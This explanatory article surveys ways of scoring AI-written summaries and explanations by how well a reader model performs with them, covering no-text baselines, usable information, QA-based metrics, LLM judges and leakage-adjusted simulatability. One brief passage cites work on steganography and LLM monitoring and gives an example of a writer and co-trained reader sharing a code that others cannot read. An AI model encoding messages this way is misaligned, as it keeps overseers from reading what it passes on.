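# Judging AI-written summaries and explanations by how useful they are to another model

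## How a text is scored by what a reader can do with it

One way to judge a text from an AI model is to give it to a second model, set that model a task, and count how often it succeeds. The text may be a summary, an image caption, an explanation of why a model behaved as it did, or a reasoning trace (the step-by-step working a model writes before its answer). The model that produces the text is the writer, the model or person that receives it is the reader, and the reader's success at the task is the text's downstream score. Researchers like these scores because a model can read thousands of texts in the time a person needs for a few, and because a score computed by a program can also serve as a training target for the writer. But a high score is hard to interpret, because it may mean that the text is true and that people could use it too, or only that one particular reader can decode it.

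### The parts of the measurement

For example, a product team meets for an hour and decides to move a launch from March to June. The transcript is the source. The writer condenses it into a one-page summary, which is the text. The reader is a colleague who missed the meeting, and the task is to answer twenty questions after reading the summary, such as which month the product will launch, who objected to the new supplier, and how much the team will spend on packaging. A second model can replace the colleague with no other change to the procedure.

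A change in any of these parts can change the score. A page full of names and dates does well on questions about names and dates, but badly on questions about why the team chose as it did. *Extrinsic Summarization Evaluation* (Murray, Kleinbauer and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment on "why" questions. Participants received the recordings of several design meetings and one of several kinds of summary, and had to work out what the team had decided, which alternatives its members had proposed, and the arguments on each side. Automatic summaries helped them more than lists of key words did. Some summaries were based on speech recognition, and its errors made participants less satisfied, but participants changed how they browsed the recordings and still finished the task. A resourceful reader can make up for a poor text and so raise its score above what the text alone deserves.

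An experiment of this kind is an extrinsic evaluation, which judges a text by its effect on a task someone uses it for. An intrinsic evaluation judges the text by its own properties. Afantenos, Karkaletsis and Stamatopoulos, in *Summarization from medical documents*, list some that evaluators look at, such as whether the sentences are complete, whether each pronoun has something to refer to, how readable the summary is, and how closely it keeps to the source. Evaluators can also compare a summary with an ideal one that a person wrote. ROUGE, for many years the standard automatic measure, does this by counting the short word sequences the two share.

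Intrinsic measures are easy to run and repeat, but a document can have many good summaries, and people often disagree about which sentences belong in one. A summary with the right content in different words loses points under ROUGE. Murray and colleagues quote the computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones's deeper objection that "it is impossible to evaluate summaries properly without knowing what they are for". Extrinsic evaluation addresses this objection but takes more work, because somebody has to do the task the summary is meant to support.

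### Reading tests with people

For decades, the reader in these tests was a person. *A Re-Evaluation of Machine-Generated Abstracts* (1960) reports an experiment in which twenty-five people in five matched groups took a 72-question test, with each group using a different form of the same documents. The groups were about equally good at picking out the relevant documents, but the group with the complete text scored significantly higher on the test. This suggested that abstracts were good enough for choosing what to read, but not for replacing the full text. Rath, Resnick and Savage (1961) found the same pattern with a set of 100 questions in *Comparisons of four types of lexical indicators of content*.

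Morris, Kasper and Adams (1992), in *The Effects and Limitations of Automated Text Condensing on Reading Comprehension Performance*, reported a more favourable result. They used a fairly simple algorithm to extract parts of a document, and people who read the extracts did as well on comprehension questions as people who read the original. The reasoning behind such tests is that an informative summary should be able to replace its source. Equal scores are good evidence of that only if the questions are hard to answer without the text. If people can answer them from general knowledge, they will score equally well with any version of the text or with no text at all.

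The US government completed a much larger test, SUMMAC, in May 1998. *The TIPSTER SUMMAC Text Summarization Evaluation* (Mani, House and colleagues, 1999) describes how 51 professional information analysts each spent 16 to 20 hours on the work. In one task, the analysts decided whether a newspaper document was relevant to a given topic, without knowing whether they had the full document or a summary. Mani and colleagues measured accuracy by F-score, which combines the share of documents marked relevant that were relevant with the share of relevant documents that the analysts found.

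| What the analyst saw | Seconds per decision | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 59 | 0.67 |
| Automatic summary, any length | 33 | 0.64 |
| Automatic summary, at most a tenth of the source | 20 | 0.53 |
| The first tenth of the source | 23 | 0.42 |

Mani and colleagues found no significant difference between scores of 0.67 and 0.64, but their test could not detect a gap smaller than about 0.10, so there may still have been a modest loss. Most of the lost accuracy came from analysts missing relevant documents, which suggests that the summaries had left out the information that made those documents relevant. Human judgments were also noisy. When fourteen analysts judged the same full documents, they were unanimous on only 16.6% of the decisions.

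SUMMAC also had a question-answering task, which Mani and colleagues classed as intrinsic. Evaluators wrote questions, marked the source passages that answered them, and checked whether each summary contained those passages. They didn't have to answer the questions from the summary. Scores from a program that measured the overlap between summaries and marked passages correlated with the evaluators' scores at above 0.97, which suggested that a program could do the checking. Later question-answering metrics had a model answer the questions.

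*Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation* (2025) applies the extrinsic approach to both people and language models, judging market commentary by the investment decisions they make after reading it. Human-written closing-bell reports, which summarize the market at the end of a trading day, significantly improved the models' decisions.

### The gain

A raw score of 14 out of 20 credits the summary with everything the reader already knew. The remedy is to test the same reader on the same questions without the text and subtract. That second result is the no-text baseline, and the difference is the gain:

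G(z) = E[s(R(q, z))] − E[s(R(q))]

Here z is the text and q is a question from the test. R(q, z) is the answer the reader gives when it has the text, and R(q) is the answer the same reader gives from the question alone. The function s scores an answer, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. E is the average over all the questions, and over repeated attempts if the reader's answers vary.

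Suppose the reader of the meeting summary answers 8 of the 20 questions correctly with no text, 14 with the summary and 18 with the full transcript, for average scores of 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90. The summary's gain over no text is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30, and the transcript's is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, so the summary provides 0.30 / 0.50, or 60%, of the transcript's gain. Dividing 14 by 18 instead gives 78%, which overstates the summary's usefulness because both numbers include the 8 questions the reader can answer with no text.

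The gain is a net figure, so six extra correct answers may mean that the reader got six more questions right, or that it got nine more right but the summary misled it on three it had answered correctly before. Anyone who cares about misleading texts needs both counts. Twenty questions also give only a rough estimate of the gain. Even if six answers go from wrong to right and none goes the other way, the standard error is about 0.10, so another twenty questions could easily yield a gain of 0.20 or 0.40.

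The gain also depends on the reader. A reader who knows the company well might get 13 right unaided and 15 with the same page, for a gain of 0.10. The page is just as good, but this reader had less to learn from it.

### Usable information

Classical information theory has no place for differences between readers. Claude Shannon's mutual information measures how far knowing one thing, X, reduces uncertainty about another, Y, for an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put a limited observer in its place. They describe that observer by a set of predictors, V, which holds all the ways of predicting that the observer has available. Each predictor f takes a text x, or no text (written ∅), and returns a probability for every possible answer. The uncertainty that remains once the observer has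 the text is

H_V(Y | X) = the minimum, over all f in V, of E[−log f[x](y)]

The term −log f[x](y) is a penalty, small when the predictor gave the true answer y a high probability and large when it gave it a low one. The formula averages the penalty over all cases and keeps the result of the best predictor in the set (strictly an infimum, the limit that the predictors can approach). H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity without the text. Usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

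I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

When a yes-or-no question has two equally likely answers, the best prediction without the text is 50–50, and the penalty is 1 bit, using logarithms to base 2. If the best predictor in V, given the text, always assigns the right answer a probability of 0.9, the penalty falls to about 0.15 bits, so the text holds about 0.85 bits of usable information for that observer. If V contains every possible predictor, the formula gives Shannon's mutual information.

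Encryption shows how much usable information and mutual information can differ. Xu and colleagues consider a message encrypted with RSA, a common encryption scheme, using a public key that everyone knows. An observer with unlimited computation could work out the plain text from the encrypted text, so both have the same mutual information with anything one might want to predict. But a person or an ordinary language model can use the plain text and gets almost nothing from the encrypted text. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) starts with the same case to explain why mutual information cannot measure how hard a dataset is for a given model. Encrypting the inputs makes the task far harder but doesn't change the mutual information.

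In the meeting example, encrypting the summary would lower the reader's score to about 8 correct answers, a gain of zero. Decrypting it would bring the score back to 14, even though both versions contain the same facts about the meeting.

Decryption thus creates usable information, although in Shannon's theory no computation on a source can increase its mutual information with anything else (the data processing inequality). A summary that draws only on the transcript therefore cannot contain more information about the meeting than the transcript does. It can still be more useful to a reader who has ten minutes, or to a model that loses track of long documents.

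Unlike the gain, V-information is never negative. Xu and colleagues require V to include predictors that ignore the text, so having the text never hurts on average. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure for one input and one answer, which is negative when the model would have done better to ignore the input. An actual reader may be unable to ignore a confident falsehood, so a bad enough summary could reduce its correct answers from 8 to 5, a gain of −0.15.

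*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) brings the theory close to the formula for G. It replaces the logarithmic penalty with any measure of success, such as accuracy, partly because comparisons of probabilities between different language models are brittle and sensitive to style. Usable information is then the best result a class of readers can achieve with the text, minus the best it can achieve without it. In the paper's example, a French text is full of information but has no value to readers who know only English. G still differs from this measure because it records what one reader achieved, not the best that a class of readers could achieve, so a low gain may come from a reader that used the text badly as easily as from a text with nothing useful in it.

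### Four properties that one score can confuse

The gain measures only informativeness, which is how much the text helps this reader with these questions. People who see a high downstream score tend to credit the text with truth, faithfulness and legibility as well. A text is true if it agrees with the facts, here the facts of the meeting. Faithfulness applies to a text that describes how a model reached its output, and such a text is faithful if the description matches what the model did. Legibility is how easily a named kind of reader, here the people on the product team, can follow the text.

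Each can occur without the other three. In the examples below, the team has moved its launch to June, and the question is which month the product will launch in.

| Only this property | Text | What is going on |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | "Lnch MAR kk" | This reader trained together with the writer and has learned that "kk" means "add three months", so it answers June. At face value the text is false, the team cannot follow it, and it gives no account of how the writer found the month. |
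| Truth | "¬∃m (Meeting(m) ∧ ¬Tuesday(m))" | The team does meet only on Tuesdays. The formula has no bearing on the launch, few of the team can read it, and it describes nothing that the writer did. |
| Faithfulness | "p(Mar)=.61 > p(Jun)=.39 ⇒ Mar" | The writer did compute these two probabilities and pick the larger. Its conclusion is wrong, a reader who accepts it answers wrongly, and most of the team would not know what the line meant. |
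| Legibility | "The launch is in March. I took the month from the chair's closing remarks." | Anyone can read it. The month is wrong, and the writer never used the closing remarks. |

On this question, only the first text has a positive gain. The true formula doesn't change the reader's prediction, and the other two texts shift it towards the wrong month. But the ranking depends on the reader. An outside reader, one that had no part in the writer's training, would probably take "MAR" literally, and the text with the highest gain would then score as badly as the false statement in the last row.

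## Question-answering metrics for summaries

In the SUMMAC test, people wrote the questions and looked for the answers in each summary. A question-answering metric uses models for both tasks. Researchers designed the best-known of these metrics between 2019 and 2021, with models far weaker than today's. Some are still in use. For example, *QFS-Composer* (2026), which presents a summarization system for less-resourced languages, uses QAGS and QuestEval.

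### From a text to a score

Most of these metrics follow the same five steps:

1. A program picks phrases from a text to serve as answers, such as names, dates or noun phrases.
2. A model, the question generator, turns each phrase and the sentence around it into a question. From "The packaging budget is $40,000" it might produce "How much is the packaging budget?"
3. The reader receives the question with a different text and decides whether that text contains an answer at all.
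4. If it does, the reader gives the answer.
5. A program compares the reader's answer with the original phrase, and the average over all questions is the score.

The last step usually compares the two answers using exact match or token F1. Exact match gives 1 if the answers are the same and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of the fraction of the reader's words that appear in the expected answer and the fraction of the expected answer's words that the reader gave.

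The meaning of the score depends on which text supplies the questions. To measure coverage, the questions come from the source or a human-written reference summary, and the reader answers them from the summary under test. To measure factual consistency, the questions come from the summary under test, and the reader answers them from the source.

Strictly, only coverage tests measure whether a summary is useful to a reader, because the reader must do a downstream task using only the summary. In a consistency test, the reader works from the source, and the score measures how far the source supports the summary's claims. This is evidence that the claims are true, at least if the source is true, but the reader doesn't use the summary to do a task.

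*Question Answering as an Automatic Evaluation Metric for News Article Summarization* (Eyal, Baumel and Elhadad, 2019) introduced a coverage metric called APES and presented it as an extrinsic evaluation. APES blanks out the names of people, places and organizations in a reference summary, one at a time, and has a reader fill each blank using the candidate summary. *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality* (Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth, 2020) extended the idea to full questions about any noun phrase, in a metric called QAEval. Both metrics rely on the person who wrote the reference to decide which facts are important enough to ask about.

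Three other metrics measure a summary's consistency with its source. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) takes the expected answer to each question from the summary and checks whether a reader can find it in the source. Durmus, He and Diab called this property faithfulness, meaning agreement with a document, not with a model's internal process. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) proposed QAGS, in which the reader answers each question once from the summary and once from the source, and the score compares the two answers. *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) kept the same overall design and searched for the best component at each step.

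### One summary scored in both directions

Suppose the source for a meeting summary reads, "On Tuesday the product team moved the launch to June 9. Dana objected to the new supplier. The packaging budget is $40,000." The summary reads, "On Tuesday the product team moved the launch to July 9. The packaging budget is $40,000." It omits Dana's objection and gives the wrong launch date.

For coverage, four questions come from the source and the reader sees only the summary:

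| Question | Expected answer | Reader's answer | Exact match | Token F1 | Any answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On what day did the team move the launch? | Tuesday | Tuesday | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| To what date did the team move the launch? | June 9 | July 9 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Who objected to the new supplier? | Dana | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| How much is the packaging budget? | $40,000 | $40,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
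| **Coverage** | | | **0.50** | **0.63** | **0.75** |

For consistency, three questions come from the summary and the reader sees only the source:

| Question | Expected answer | Reader's answer | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On what day did the team move the launch? | Tuesday | Tuesday | 1 | 1 |
| To what date did the team move the launch? | July 9 | June 9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| How much is the packaging budget? | $40,000 | $40,000 | 1 | 1 |
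| **Consistency** | | | **0.67** | **0.83** |

The omission does not affect consistency, because a summary that never mentions Dana produces no question about Dana. Cutting the summary to "The packaging budget is $40,000" would raise consistency to 1 and lower coverage by exact match to 0.25. The false date scores 0.5 on token F1, because "June 9" and "July 9" share one of their two words.

The "any answer" column is the approach that Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, took to coverage. QuestEval combines both directions. For a source D and a summary S, it computes

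Precision = the average, over questions q from S with expected answer r, of F1(answer to q from D, r)

Recall = Σ W(q, D) · (1 − P(unanswerable | S, q)) / Σ W(q, D), summed over questions q from D

Score = 2 · Precision · Recall / (Precision + Recall)

Precision is the consistency score. Recall is a coverage score in which P(unanswerable | S, q) is the probability the reader assigns to the summary not containing an answer. W(q, D) weights each question by its importance, using a model that Scialom and colleagues trained to predict which questions a human-written summary would answer. They counted answerability instead of correct answers because token F1 gives zero to a correct answer that shares no words with the expected one, such as "ACL" for "Association for Computational Linguistics". They acknowledged that recall therefore ignores wrong answers.

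With equal weights and a reader that is certain about answerability, the meeting summary has a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.75, for a QuestEval score of 0.79. Correcting the date would raise precision to 1 but leave recall unchanged, so the score would rise only to 0.86. That increase of 0.07 greatly understates how much the correction would matter to a colleague who needs to know the launch date.

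### Agreement with human ratings

Researchers validate a metric by having people rate a set of summaries and calculating how well the metric's scores correlate with the ratings. Most early studies used two collections of news articles, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. CNN/Daily Mail summaries tend to copy phrases from the article, while each XSum summary is a single sentence that rewords a BBC article more freely. Other studies used data from the Text Analysis Conference (TAC), a series of evaluations in which experts rated many systems' summaries of the same documents.

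Eyal and colleagues compared APES with the Pyramid score. To compute that score, people identify the pieces of information in several reference summaries and check which ones the candidate summary expresses. Deutsch and colleagues used expert ratings of how well a summary met an information need (responsiveness) or how much important content it had (relevance). For FEQA, crowdworkers first discarded sentences that made no sense, then judged whether each remaining sentence agreed with the source. For QAGS, three workers judged each sentence of 235 CNN/Daily Mail summaries and 239 XSum summaries, and Wang and colleagues took the majority vote.

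The table shows Pearson correlations for individual summaries or sentences, where 1 is perfect linear agreement and 0 is none. The last column has the best result for any version of ROUGE, the word-overlap measure, in the same test.

| Metric | Human rating | Data | Correlation | Best ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APES | Pyramid score | TAC 2011, one topic | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| QAEval (token F1) | Responsiveness | TAC 2008 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
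| QAEval (token F1) | Relevance | CNN/Daily Mail | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| FEQA | Consistency | CNN/Daily Mail | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| FEQA | Consistency | XSum | 0.26 | −0.03 |
| QAGS | Consistency | CNN/Daily Mail | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| QAGS | Consistency | XSum | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| QuestEval | Consistency | SummEval | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| QuestEval | Relevance | SummEval | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| QAFactEval | Consistency | SummEval | 0.61 | not tested |

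The QuestEval comparison used SummEval, a set of expert ratings of CNN/Daily Mail summaries, and gave ROUGE eleven reference summaries per article. With only one reference, as in most datasets, ROUGE's correlation with the relevance ratings fell to 0.19.

Correlations from different rows are hard to compare because the summaries and raters differ. When Scialom and colleagues ran their own version of QAGS on SummEval, its correlation with consistency was only 0.20. Disagreement among human raters also limits how high the correlations can go. The QAGS raters' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.51 for CNN/Daily Mail and 0.34 for XSum.

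The consistency metrics have a clear advantage over word overlap in most of these tests, but the coverage metrics have almost none. The APES result is weaker than it looks. Eyal and colleagues used only the TAC topic "Investigations and Trials", because summaries on the other topics contained too few names for fill-in-the-blank questions. When Deutsch and colleagues repeated the test with the standard calculation, which compares summaries of the same documents and then averages over document sets, APES stayed at 0.61 but the best version of ROUGE rose to 0.74.

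QAEval is much better at ranking whole systems. When Deutsch and colleagues averaged each system's scores over all its summaries, the Pearson correlation on CNN/Daily Mail rose from 0.30 to 0.82, while the best version of ROUGE reached 0.64. On TAC 2008, QAEval's correlation of 0.90 equalled that of the Pyramid score, which requires expert annotation. They attributed the difference to the number of questions. A TAC summary's score was based on about 110 questions and a system's on more than 5,000, so much of the noise cancelled out. The metric is therefore more reliable for comparing two systems than for judging one text, which matters if the score is used as a training reward for each text.

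QuestEval's combined precision and recall score did best on average over the four qualities the experts rated, but it was worse than precision alone at detecting inconsistency. Precision alone had a correlation of 0.47 with consistency and 0.22 with relevance, while recall alone had correlations of 0.31 and 0.38. Durmus and colleagues had argued for keeping the two measurements separate, because a summary can include the right content and still misstate it.

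Fabbri and colleagues also tested how well metrics could detect whether a summary contains any factual inconsistency. On a benchmark of six datasets, QAFactEval had a balanced accuracy of 77.8% (the average of its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent summaries, where guessing gives 50%), compared with 68.2% for QuestEval. The best metric based on entailment, which checks whether a sentence in the source implies each sentence of the summary, had 75.7%. Combining QAFactEval with an entailment metric and tuning the result on human labels raised the balanced accuracy to 79.5%.

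All these studies validated the metrics against people's ratings, not against how well people perform tasks with the summaries.

### Where the errors arise

Each step of the pipeline can go wrong, and the studies above measured several of the failures separately.

A metric can catch a false claim only if one of its questions is about that claim. When Fabbri and colleagues restricted answers to names, they got about three answers per summary, and accuracy on their validation data fell from 77.5% to 66.4%. Deutsch and colleagues wrote 801 questions by hand and compared them with the pieces of information that Pyramid annotators had marked. Questions about names covered 57% of the pieces, and questions about all noun phrases covered 91%. Even those questions missed some details. For a sentence about the arrest of a Turkish novelist, the question is who was arrested. The nationality is part of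 the answer, so there is no separate question about it.

A question about a false claim can also fail to expose it. Suppose the meeting summary falsely said that Dana supported the new supplier. The question would be "Who supported the new supplier?" The correct response is that the source does not say, but a careless reader would find Dana's name next to the supplier and answer "Dana". That answer matches the summary, so the false claim goes undetected.

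Deciding whether a text contains the answer to a question proved to be one of the hardest steps. Deutsch and colleagues used a question-answering model trained on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, half of which have no answer in the passage. The model's F-score for spotting answerable questions was 92 on SQuAD, 75 on CNN/Daily Mail summaries and only 52 on TAC 2008. On TAC, only 14% of the questions had an answer in the summary. This probably explains part of the drop, because when few questions are answerable, even a modest false-positive rate can produce more false answers than real ones.

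Detecting unanswerable questions matters more for summaries than for most other texts, because summaries are meant to leave things out. Fabbri and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 77.5% to 67.4% without their two answerability checks. One check removed questions that the question-answering model could not answer even from the summary used to generate them, and the other gave a score of zero when the source had no answer. The checks also made mistakes. In one example, an article said that a band would perform two shows and the summary repeated it, but the model classified "Who will perform two shows?" as unanswerable from the article, so the metric penalized a true statement.

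Scialom and colleagues improved this step a little by pairing questions with unrelated passages during training. People wrote the unanswerable questions in SQuAD to look answerable, whereas a question about a summary is usually unanswerable because the fact is missing.

Exact match can reject a correct answer because it is worded differently from the expected one. In the TAC data, a person accepted 84% of the question-answering model's answers to questions it had correctly judged answerable, while exact match accepted only 31%. In one case, the expected answer was "The February assassination", and the model answered with the killing of Lebanon's former prime minister Rafiq Hariri, which is the same event. Fabbri and colleagues replaced exact match with a model trained on human judgements of whether answers agree, and accuracy rose from 68.4% to 77.5%.

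Error checks of FEQA and QAGS found similar problems in different proportions. Durmus and colleagues inspected 100 FEQA questions and attributed errors on 14% to answerability and on 16% to matching. Wang and colleagues inspected 400 QAGS questions about XSum summaries. The question-answering model answered 32.5% wrongly from the article but only 1.75% wrongly from the summary, and matching failed on 8%. The model did worse on the longer text, which is a problem for consistency metrics because they need accurate answers from the source.

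Early results were mixed on whether a better reader would fix most of this. Wang and colleagues tried three readers for QAGS, and the best on SQuAD had the lowest correlation with human ratings on CNN/Daily Mail. Fabbri and colleagues found that swapping the reader changed accuracy by less than two points, though they used the same model to decide answerability throughout. When Deutsch and colleagues had a person do the work of both the reader and the answer matching on a small TAC sample, the correlation rose from 0.31 to 0.58, close to the Pyramid score's 0.63. The sample was too small for statistical significance, and the same change made no clear difference on CNN/Daily Mail.

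Eyal and colleagues' APES results include a check on the reader model, which answered 85.5% of the questions correctly when given the reference summaries that all the questions came from. Every answer was in those summaries, so the other 14.5% were the model's errors rather than faults in the summaries.

Questions that a person would not ask can work surprisingly well when a model answers them. Question generators often copy most of the original sentence into the question, while people ask short ones. Deutsch and colleagues found that the long questions ranked summarization systems at least as well as expert-written ones, and suggested that the extra words helped the model find the right passage. Fabbri and colleagues also got their best results from the generator with the longest and least natural questions.

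A current language model can answer questions from memory, which the reader models in APES, FEQA, QAGS and QAEval could not do because they selected their answers from the text they were given. If the model learned about a news story in training, it may name a person whom the summary leaves out, and the summary then gets credit for information it lacks. In a consistency test, the model might confirm a claim that is true but absent from the source.

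The no-text baseline would expose this in a coverage test, but neither APES nor QAEval subtracts one. BLANC, a 2020 metric that Fabbri and colleagues included in their comparison, does something similar with a different task, measuring how much better a model fills in hidden words with the summary than without it.

### Current language models as question generators and readers

The survey *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025) concluded that question-answering metrics depend on good questions and a strong answering model. Large language models can write the questions and answer them without special training.

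*Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) describes a simple version. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, writes yes-or-no questions and answers them from both the article and the summary, with "Unknown" as a third option. These answers are easy to compare, which avoids the problem of strict matching. However, two "Unknown" answers count as agreement, so a question that neither text answers raises the consistency score. If only the article's answer is "Unknown", the question counts towards a separate hallucination score. The question generator also writes an answer key, and the share of answers from the summary that match it is used to check the system itself.

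*LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to documents of up to 27,000 words, including patents and government reports. A language model writes several types of question, including "how" and "why", and ranks them by importance. Coverage is the share of questions written from the source that the model can answer from the summary. For consistency, the model uses the source to answer questions written from the summary, and a program compares these answers with the summary's own. The model is told to use only what the text states and to return "UNANSWERABLE" otherwise, to discourage answers from memory. This instruction may reduce reliance on memory, but it does not measure how much remains.

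Nguyen and colleagues compared the metric's scores with human ratings on seven datasets. The highest Kendall correlations they report on long documents are 0.738 for coverage and 0.683 for consistency. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.738 means that the metric and the human raters put about 87% of pairs of summaries in the same order. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the metric agreed with people better than QuestEval and QAEval did, particularly on long documents.

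LongSumEval still has some of the weaknesses of earlier metrics. Like QuestEval, it counts a question as covered if the reader finds any answer, so a false date still passes the coverage test. Whether the consistency test flags "July 9" depends on how similar two answers must be to count as a match. The model also writes only 6 to 12 questions per document and 4 to 10 per summary. Wang and colleagues found that QAGS's correlation on CNN/Daily Mail rose from about 0.41 with 10 questions to 0.55 with 20. Ranking questions by importance may partly compensate for asking fewer of them, but a dozen questions cannot address most of the claims in a long patent.

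### Comparison with direct judging

A current model can also judge a summary without using questions. It reads the summary alongside the source, then gives a score or lists the errors and omissions it finds. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) places question answering among the earlier methods for checking consistency and notes that recent studies have models judge summaries directly.

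*Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for finding omissions in answers to queries, rather than in summaries. The researchers knew which background texts each answer had drawn on and which it had left out. One method had a language model write questions, answer them from each text and compare the answers. Another gave the model everything in one prompt and told it to list the covered and missing facts. The single prompt did surprisingly well against the more complex methods, though it was less robust and its results were less detailed and harder to interpret.

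*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad, 2024) similarly found that direct judging of consistency, done by ChatGPT, was the most robust method it tested, though all the methods did much worse on cases where surface features did not reveal the answer. Adding harmless sentences with no real content to a summary raised its score on most of the metrics. A metric that averages over questions can be inflated this way. In the meeting example, adding "This happened on Tuesday" would create one more easy question and raise consistency by token F1 from 0.83 to 0.88, even though the false date would remain.

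Direct judges have biases of their own. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) analysed over 94,000 model judgements and found that nearly all the judges increasingly preferred model-written summaries to human-written ones as the wording of the two diverged. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) shows that a judge's agreement with human ratings changes when a five-point scale runs from 0 to 4 or from 3 to 7 instead of 1 to 5. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* found more information about quality in the judges' internal activations than in their scores, so a score may leave out some of what the model has detected. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) tested factuality evaluators on progressively worse answers and found that some were less sensitive to subtle errors.

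Some evaluators now have a language model check summaries one fact at a time. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) uses a language model to match and verify individual facts in summaries from 28 models. The judge's decisions agreed closely with human annotations on 120 summaries, and three different judge models ranked the 28 summarizers similarly. Checking individual facts keeps much of the detail of a question-answering metric, with fewer steps that can fail.

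For finding errors and omissions, direct judging now looks at least as good as asking questions, and it is simpler. The evidence is thin, because neither Dejl and colleagues nor Ramprasad tested the models of 2026. A direct judge sees the source, so it never has to rely on the summary. It can report that the summary omits the objection to the supplier, or predict that a colleague will find the summary useful, but finding out what a reader can do with the summary alone still requires withholding the source and asking questions.

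## Explanations scored by how well a reader predicts the model

Researchers often score an explanation of a model's answer by whether it helps a reader predict what the model will do, a property they call simulatability. They do this because there is usually no record of the model's reasons to check the explanation against, whereas a reader can check a summary against its document. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the model's actual output, even when that output is wrong.

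*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the task. In forward simulation, the reader predicts the model's output on the input that the explanation is about. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees the original input, output and explanation, then predicts the output on a changed input.

### Leakage

In forward simulation, the simpler version, a model answers a multiple-choice question and explains its choice. The reader predicts which option the model chose, first from the question alone and then with the explanation, and researchers measure how much the explanation improves the predictions.

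"The answer is B because B fits best" earns a perfect score even though it explains nothing. An explanation can also leak the answer less blatantly. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a question about what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard, with the options "passing out", "death" and "exhaustion". The explanation is that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. A reader could pick the right option from that sentence without seeing the question.

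Human explanations also leak the answer. Hase and colleagues tested explanations people had written for CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, and SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their reader, a small language model called T5, could recover the answer from the explanation alone about 85% of the time on CommonsenseQA and 97% on SNLI. Because most good explanations give away the answer, Hase and colleagues kept the leaking ones. They scored leaking and non-leaking explanations separately and averaged the two results.

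Let x be the question, e the explanation and ŷ the model's answer. 1[ŷ | x, e] is 1 if the reader predicts ŷ correctly from the question and the explanation, and 0 otherwise. 1[ŷ | x] is the same for the question alone, and 1[ŷ | e] for the explanation alone. An explanation counts as leaking if 1[ŷ | e] = 1. The leakage-adjusted simulatability score, LAS, is then

LAS₀ = average of (1[ŷ | x, e] − 1[ŷ | x]) over the explanations that do not leak

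LAS₁ = average of (1[ŷ | x, e] − 1[ŷ | x]) over the explanations that leak

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

Suppose a model explains 100 answers and 80 of the explanations leak:

| Explanations | Number | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60 | 80 | +0.25 |
| Not leaking | 20 | 12 | 10 | −0.10 |
| All | 100 | 72 | 90 | +0.18 |

The ordinary gain is 0.18, but LAS is (0.25 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.075. The explanations that do not give away the answer slightly mislead the reader, which the ordinary gain does not show.

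The adjustment made a large difference. On CommonsenseQA, the reader's accuracy was 90.1% with human explanations and 92.3% with those of a model trained to answer questions and then justify its answers. But the LAS, in percentage points, was 14.7 for the human explanations and −1.3 for the model's, with the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero. The best model had a LAS of 10.3.

Hase and two colleagues also took the reader's role themselves on 600 examples. Their judgements of leakage correlated fairly well with T5's (0.53), but their gains on individual examples correlated only modestly with T5's (0.29). Crowdworkers' ratings of explanation quality did not track LAS, and leakage was the best predictor of a high rating.

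LAS reduces the influence of leaking explanations but doesn't remove it, because they still determine half of the score. In the table, they contribute all of the positive part of the score. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, point out that LAS is undefined if every explanation leaks, and can be very high if all but one do. If 99 explanations leak with a gain of 0.25 and the last one turns a wrong prediction into a right one, a gain of 1, LAS is (0.25 + 1) / 2 = 0.625.

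### Explanations as teaching material

Pruthi and colleagues avoided leakage by removing the explanations before the test. They compare the reader to a student who wants to predict a university's admissions decisions. The student studies past applications and their outcomes, and may also see the committee's reasons. The student is then tested on new applications without reasons. A reason such as "We received far too many applications" will not help, and neither will one that only restates the decision.

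In the experiments, the teacher f_T is the model to be explained and the student f_S is a second model that learns to imitate it. The student's score is its simulation accuracy, the share of new inputs on which the two agree:

A(f_S, f_T) = E[1{f_S(x) = f_T(x)}]

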